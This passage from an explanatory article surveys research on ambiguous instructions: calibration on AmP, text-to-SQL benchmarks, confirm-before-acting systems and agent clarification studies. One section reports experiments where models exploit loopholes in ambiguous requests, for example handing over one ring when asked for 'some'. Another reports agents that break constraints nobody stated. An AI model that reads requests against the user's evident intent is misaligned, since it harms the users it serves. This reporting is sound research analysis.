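| Inverse scope | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Pronoun | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Conjunction | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

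Llama-13B never wrote a correct formula, so its FDM is 1.00. Its FIM is still good because FIM only measures how the model weighs two correct formulas it is given against each other.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion from this experiment, and in their conference slides they describe the models as "almost perfectly calibrated". The paper gives no baseline for judging that, but one can be calculated. A model that ignored the prompt and always answered 0.5 would have squared errors ranging from 0 (when r is 0.5) to 0.25 (when r is 0 or 1), with an average of 0.10 over the 11 ratios. A model that always wrote the more common reading in its prompt would have an FDM of about 0.45.

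The scope results are clearly better than both baselines. All six models have an FIM of 0.03 to 0.05 on scope, and every model except Llama-13B has an FDM of about 0.2, so they do follow the mix. On pronouns, however, three of the four Codegen models have an FIM of 0.10, the same as always answering 0.5, and the smallest has 0.16. "Almost perfectly" is too strong even for scope, since an FIM of 0.03 corresponds to a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

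Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that a mixed prompt could equally come from labelling mistakes, which a strong model might learn to ignore. They report no test with plainly mislabelled examples, so the scope results don't show whether a model recognizes two legitimate readings or copies the frequencies in its prompt. AmP can also generate unambiguous sentences, so a researcher could pair some of them with wrong formulas and compare the results.

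Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that dataset builders should collect several people's readings of each sentence, at least for test data. For training, it may be enough to pair similar sentences with different readings. They acknowledge that AmP has only English sentences from a fixed set of templates, uses one style of logical form, and gives no conversational context. They also note that they did not tune how the models generate outputs to encourage variety, which might have raised the ZM5 scores.

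### Ambiguous database questions

Later work has mostly moved to SQL, the standard language for querying databases. At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Saparina and Lapata introduced AMBROSIA in *A Benchmark for Parsing Ambiguous Questions into Database Queries*. It has 1,277 ambiguous questions written by people, with a clear rewording for each reading. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" could mean the activities at each gym or only those that all gyms share. AMBROSIA covers scope, attachment and a type that Saparina and Lapata call vagueness, which also counts as ambiguity under the definitions used here. An example of vagueness is "Who issued CD Special?" when the answer could be a bank or a branch.

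The best model, Llama 3 70B, produced 30.7% of the correct queries for ambiguous questions, compared with 64.5% for the clear rewordings. It found every reading for only 1.9% of ambiguous questions, despite instructions to look for them. It also strongly favored certain readings. For example, in "Show the writers and editors on a work-for-hire", the contract could apply to both groups or only to the editors. When the model got at least one reading of such a question right, it was the "both" reading 98% of the time.

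One remedy, proposed in *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025), is to find the readings before writing the code. A language model writes out its preferred readings in plain English, a specially trained model adds the missing ones, and a parser translates each into SQL. This method found every reading for 30.5% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous test questions.

Training on several valid answers worked better. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) rewarded a model for covering all the answers to an ambiguous question and for not adding extra ones to a clear question. Their 4-billion-parameter model found every reading for 74.1% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 18.3% for a 235-billion-parameter model without this training. The training needed only the correct answers, not written explanations of the readings. This supports the AmP paper's call for multiple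 annotations, since annotators who disagree can supply several valid answers.

*Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used no extra training. One copy of a model proposes a reading and another has to find a different one. The system runs a query for each reading and keeps the second reading only if the results differ. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, which couldn't see the database's contents while writing queries, the method found every correct answer for 70.1% of AMBROSIA's test questions, compared with 52.0% for a direct prompt. These figures aren't comparable with the 74.1% above, because 309 of the 440 questions were unambiguous.

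### Is the other reading already there?

AmP could not show whether a model that gave one reading was also capable of the other. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence inside the models. They first asked four models of about 7 billion parameters whether sentences were ambiguous, with some of the sentences taken from AmP. On structural ambiguities, the models were right between 36% and 53% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on two models' internal activations. The probes reached 90% accuracy or more at some points in the sentence.

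That result comes from only 142 variants of one telescope sentence. The final noun often decided whether a variant was labeled ambiguous, as it was with "binoculars" but not with "book". A probe could therefore score well by learning which nouns are things to look through, without detecting ambiguity in general.

Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) test current models more directly in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*. They wrote 204 sets of three requests. In each set, one request leaves a calculation open, and the other two each specify a different way to do it. For example, "average rental price per day" could mean the average of each film's daily price, or the average price divided by the average rental length. If one film costs $6 for two days and another $6 for six, the answers are $2.00 and $1.50.

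The prompt asked for any other reasonable interpretation, but in the sets where a model got both specific requests right, it often gave only one answer to the open request. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both answers in 58% of these sets, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. Across all the sets where a model missed a reading, it could compute that reading on request 72% to 94% of the time. The models almost never offered a second reading when the wording allowed only one.

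AMBROSIA remains harder. The models could compute only 49% to 66% of the readings they missed there, so writing the query is still part of the problem. With AMBROSIA's own prompt, Sonnet 5.5 found every reading for 26 of 90 ambiguous questions and GPT-6 Sol for 18. When Xu and colleagues had the models first list the readings and then answer each one separately, the counts rose to 32 for Sonnet 5.5 and 37 for GPT-6 Sol.

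If a language model's probabilities already captured ambiguity, repeated sampling should produce both readings of an ambiguous request. Each model generated five SQL samples per request for 55 of the open requests, and no model covered both readings for more than 14 of them. When the prompt asked for assumptions and alternatives, Sonnet 5.5 gave both readings in a single response for 34. Saparina and Lapata also found that sampling did not recover the missing readings in their smaller models.

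## Why misread instructions matter for reliability and safety

A wrong reading of a database question produces a wrong number, and the user can often notice and ask again. Stengel-Eskin's safety argument is about requests where a second try may come too late. He makes it in pieces, in his research statement, on his website and in the AmP paper. Put together, it runs:

1. People often give ambiguous instructions.
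2. Systems act on those instructions, and some actions are irreversible.
3. A system that registers its uncertainty about the meaning can ask before it acts.
4. Systems that handle ambiguity well are therefore safer.

In the AmP paper, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe ambiguity as a frequent challenge and list actions that could go wrong if an instruction is misread: changing a calendar, sending an email and controlling a robot. They propose that agents ask for confirmation or clarification, and expect this to improve the safety of critical systems. Stengel-Eskin makes the point most strongly in his research statement, from about 2022, where he writes that actions in physical settings are often irreversible and that a failure to understand someone before acting "can have disastrous consequences". On his website in 2025, he wrote that safe and robust agents have to handle uncertainty,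 ambiguity and underspecification, and that these will matter more as tasks grow.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues make no such claim in their paper on ambiguous questions about images. They present the rewritten questions as a way to make a model's answers easier to interpret.

Instructions are often ambiguous and some actions are irreversible, but it takes testing to find out whether a model's uncertainty leads it to ask useful questions.

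### Asking before acting

In *Did You Mean...?*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023) ran their tests on SMCalFlow, a collection of requests to a calendar assistant, each paired with a program. They defined safety as rejecting unsuccessful programs before running them. The definition is strict because they had robots in mind as well as calendars. A system that never ran a program would be perfectly safe by this definition but useless, so they also measured usability.

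Their system, DidYouMean, works as follows:

1. The parser MISO translates the request into a program and gives each piece of the program a probability. The lowest of these is the program's confidence score.
2. If the score is high, the system runs the program.
3. If the score is low, a second model turns the program back into English, and the system shows the user this paraphrase next to the original request.
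4. The user decides whether the two mean the same thing. If they do, the system either runs the original program or parses the paraphrase and runs the result. Parsing the paraphrase can help because it lacks the typos and quirks of the original.

For the user study, the researchers sampled 100 programs evenly across confidence levels below 0.6 so that many would be wrong. Three online workers judged each paraphrase, and the majority decided. The paper reports how many programs ran and how many of those were wrong, so the number of correct ones is the difference.

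| System | Wrong programs run | Correct programs run | Programs not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Run only if confidence reaches a threshold of 0.40 | 16 | 16 | 68 |
| Ask, then run the original program | 37 | 31 | 32 |
| Ask, then parse the paraphrase | 28 | 40 | 32 |

The threshold stops 76% of the wrong programs, but also about half of the correct ones. Asking and then parsing the paraphrase stops fewer wrong programs (58%), but it yields more correct programs than running everything, because the new parse sometimes fixes an error.

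People alone were a weak filter. They rejected only 2 of the 33 correct programs but accepted 37 of the 67 wrong ones. Parsing the paraphrases then reduced the number of wrong programs from 37 to 28.

Whether this trade is good depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose each correct program has a value of 1, each wrong one does harm c, and declining to act counts as 0. Asking and re-parsing then has a net value of 40 − 28c, which is positive only if c is below about 1.4. The threshold has a net value of 16 − 16c, which is positive only if c is below 1. A wrong calendar entry may well do little enough harm for asking to be worthwhile. A robot's mistake could easily do ten times more harm than a success does good, and then it would be better to run none of these 100 programs. The sample is deliberately full of errors, so this calculation doesn't apply to ordinary requests, most of which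 the parser handled with high confidence. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme don't recommend a single threshold, because the right balance depends on the task.

They also tried to settle ambiguities by letting people choose from a list. Workers saw up to ten paraphrases for each of 100 requests, drawn this time from the whole range of model confidence. They could write their own wording if none fitted, and did so seven times. In the other 93 cases, their choices fixed 5 wrong programs but replaced 4 correct ones with wrong ones. The problem was worst at medium confidence, where several paraphrases could look equivalent but stand for subtly different programs.

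### When the question never comes

DidYouMean checks with the user only when the parser's confidence is low, so if the parser assigns high confidence to one reading of an ambiguous request, the system will act without checking. This could well happen, because the models in the AmP experiments tended to give extreme probabilities on three of the five ambiguity types.

A well-calibrated model can still misread an ambiguous instruction with high confidence. Suppose everyone who labelled a dataset took "lunch on Tuesday", said on a Monday, to mean the next day. A model that gave this reading a probability of 99% would be well calibrated against those labels, but it would book the wrong day for every user who meant the following week. The study also selected requests by low confidence and did not check whether they were ambiguous, so many of the 67 wrong programs may have been plain errors on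 clear requests. The results therefore support checking with the user when a program is likely to be wrong, but they support the claim about ambiguity only indirectly.

Even when the system asks the user to confirm, the paraphrase can preserve the ambiguity. If the program books lunch for the wrong Tuesday and the paraphrase reads "Schedule lunch on Tuesday", the user will accept it. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme acknowledge that their paraphrasing model often hid the differences between programs, so two programs could receive paraphrases with the same meaning. A useful confirmation has to specify the ambiguous detail, such as "Tuesday of next week", much as the rewritten questions about flowers replaced "kind" with "species" or "color".

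One possible answer to overconfidence is to look for signs of ambiguity inside the model. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, started from ambiguous sentences and clear rewrites of them. They ran both through a model and averaged the differences between its internal activations. This gave them one direction for each of four kinds of ambiguity: pragmatic, lexical, scope and syntactic. Pushing the activations along these directions while the model answered questions improved calibration only sometimes, so they built the directions into training instead. Their method, DART, minimizes

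L = (1 − λ) L_CE + λ ‖(I − P)(h − h₀)‖².

L_CE is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct answer. The vectors h₀ and h are the activations before and after training. P projects onto the space spanned by the ambiguity directions, so the second term penalizes any change outside that space. The weight λ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. As λ rises, training shifts from mostly teaching the answer to mostly steering further changes toward the ambiguity directions.

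The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, the set of ambiguous Google questions. A calibration error of 0 would be perfect.

| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.543 |
| Pushing activations while answering | 0.458 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain, and the ambiguity directions add a smaller one. On a second measure, which also reflects how useful the confidence scores are for decisions, DART barely differs from ordinary fine-tuning (0.778 against 0.777). Nikas and colleagues warn that their directions may not represent ambiguity itself, and they did not compare them with directions for difficulty or general uncertainty. The experiments measured how well confidence matched correctness, but did not test whether a better-calibrated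 model would ask the user any questions.

### Models that find the ambiguity and use it

A model that notices two readings of a request could still pick the one the user didn't intend. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) used three settings in which they gave models a goal that conflicted with what a user wanted, then an ambiguous request that left room for a loophole.

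In the simplest test, the prompt gave the model a supply of objects, such as gold rings, with instructions to keep as many as possible but hand them over on request. A user then asked for "some". People normally take "some" to mean more than one, so giving exactly one counted as exploiting the loophole. Llama 3.1 70B gave one object in 318 of 480 trials, or about two thirds. In a separate multiple-choice test without the competing goal, it always chose the answer that the user wanted more than one. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models tended to give more.

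The models that gave one object did so whether they had ten or ten thousand, and whatever the object cost. Choi and colleagues would expect a person to be more generous with something worth a cent. Small wording changes, such as replacing "user" with "friend", made little difference to Llama's responses.

The second setting used the same kind of ambiguity as AmP's "drank and ate or swam". In a card game, a rule might award 10 points if a card "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. For a black, heart-shaped card with an H, one way of grouping the conditions gives 10 points and the other gives 90. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out both readings of this rule and claimed the 90 points. In a parallel set of examples, the model acted as a tax agent trying to keep a client's bill low.

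To distinguish exploiting a loophole from a fixed habit of reading, the researchers paired each rule with a copy with the two payoffs swapped. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model that always groups the words the same way averages 50, and one that always finds the most profitable reading of the game rules scores 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 69.8, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash at 59.7 and GPT-4o at 55.3. Llama 3.1 70B, at 51.4, did not differ significantly from 50. In the tax version, where lower scores mean more exploitation, Qwen 2.5 72B scored lowest, at 31.2.

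These results are weaker evidence than the gold ring results, partly because the effects are smaller. Everyone also knows roughly what "some rings" means, but neither grouping of the card rule is clearly the intended one, so it is normal for a player to argue for the more favorable reading. The tax results have a further problem, because many of the models answered that the government would prefer the lower payment, which leaves no conflict to exploit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o named the higher payment as the government's preference less than 40% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 72B did so only 4% of the time. Some models reasoned that high rates can shrink revenue.

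The third setting used 36 stories that Sophie Bridgers and colleagues wrote for research on people. In one, someone asks a worker to fill the printer with "some paper", and the worker can fill it, add a single sheet or refuse. The person asking may be a boss, a colleague or a subordinate. This affects how willing people are to use a loophole, but it had no consistent effect on the models. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash again chose the loophole more often than many of the other models.

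Recognizing ambiguity is therefore not enough to make a system safe. Stengel-Eskin's argument holds only if the system also uses what it recognizes to serve the user's intended meaning. Choi and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that earlier work alluded to such safety concerns without addressing them.

The experiment doesn't show that models look for loopholes on their own, because the competing goal came from the prompt, which told the model both to keep as many objects as possible and to hand them over when asked. Giving one object literally obeys both instructions. The model also had to name a number at once, so it couldn't ask how many objects were wanted. The ambiguity and the conflict of goals often appear in the written reasoning, but the researchers caution that this reasoning may not accurately reflect how a model reached its answer. The models date from 2024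 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Do agents ask in 2026?

In two studies from October 2026, researchers gave agents incomplete instructions and recorded what they did. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, and either removed each task's goal, context or constraints or made them ambiguous. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the programs that manage a model's tools and memory), for a total of 20,160 runs.

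The table shows the percentage of runs that finished the task, the percentage that kept to its constraints, and the percentage that did both. The last column is an estimate of the percentage that would have done both if someone had answered the agents' questions.

| What was unclear | Finished | Kept to constraints | Both | Both, with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
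| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

An agent with an unclear goal usually fails to finish, which the user will probably notice. Unclear constraints are more worrying for safety, because the agent finishes the job but breaks a rule along the way, for instance by opening a protected profile. The 0.0% figure is harsh, since nobody had told the agents the rule they broke. When the instructions stated the constraints, agents followed them 98.7% of the time, which suggests that they mostly lacked information, unlike the models in the loophole study.

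The agents seldom asked for clarification. In three of the harnesses, they did so in 8.5% to 10.7% of the underspecified runs on average, and in the fourth, NullClaw, in 26.6%. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model, so whether an agent asks depends partly on the software around it. Questions were especially rare when the constraints were unclear, which is why the last column shows so little improvement there. The figures in that column are also optimistic estimates, because they assume that the answer restores everything missing and that the agent then performs as well as it does with full instructions.

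Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search the web and write long reports. They first collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one such agent. When these researchers reworded a query after seeing an answer, the final version added information to the first in 176 of 203 pairs, most often about scope, such as a period or a place. This is some evidence from real use that people leave out things they care about, though it comes from only three people.

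The team then removed such details from existing test questions and gave the altered questions to three agents, one of which used GPT-5.4. The resulting reports met the original needs less well, but their citations were about as accurate as before. A reader could therefore receive a well-sourced answer to a different question, with no reason to suspect it. All three agents most often showed no sign of noticing the missing details. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than the others in three of the four conditions, perhaps because agents tend to notice a gap only when it is large. Wen and colleagues think asking the user may be better in such cases.

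An agent that asked about every gap in its instructions would be tiresome, and many gaps don't matter. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of natural language as a replacement for formal languages, distinguishes gaps by whether the user has a preference. Someone who asks for "any reasonable color scheme" will accept many results, so no question is necessary. If the user has an unstated preference, a wrong guess is a failure. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, uses experiments to classify missing information as critical if agents consistently fail without it.

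An agent can't easily apply either test in the middle of a task, because it would have to know what the user had left out. It can more easily tell what it is about to do. Huang and colleagues recommend that harnesses let agents ask about an unresolved requirement before taking any action that depends on it, and that users first state which operations and data are allowed.
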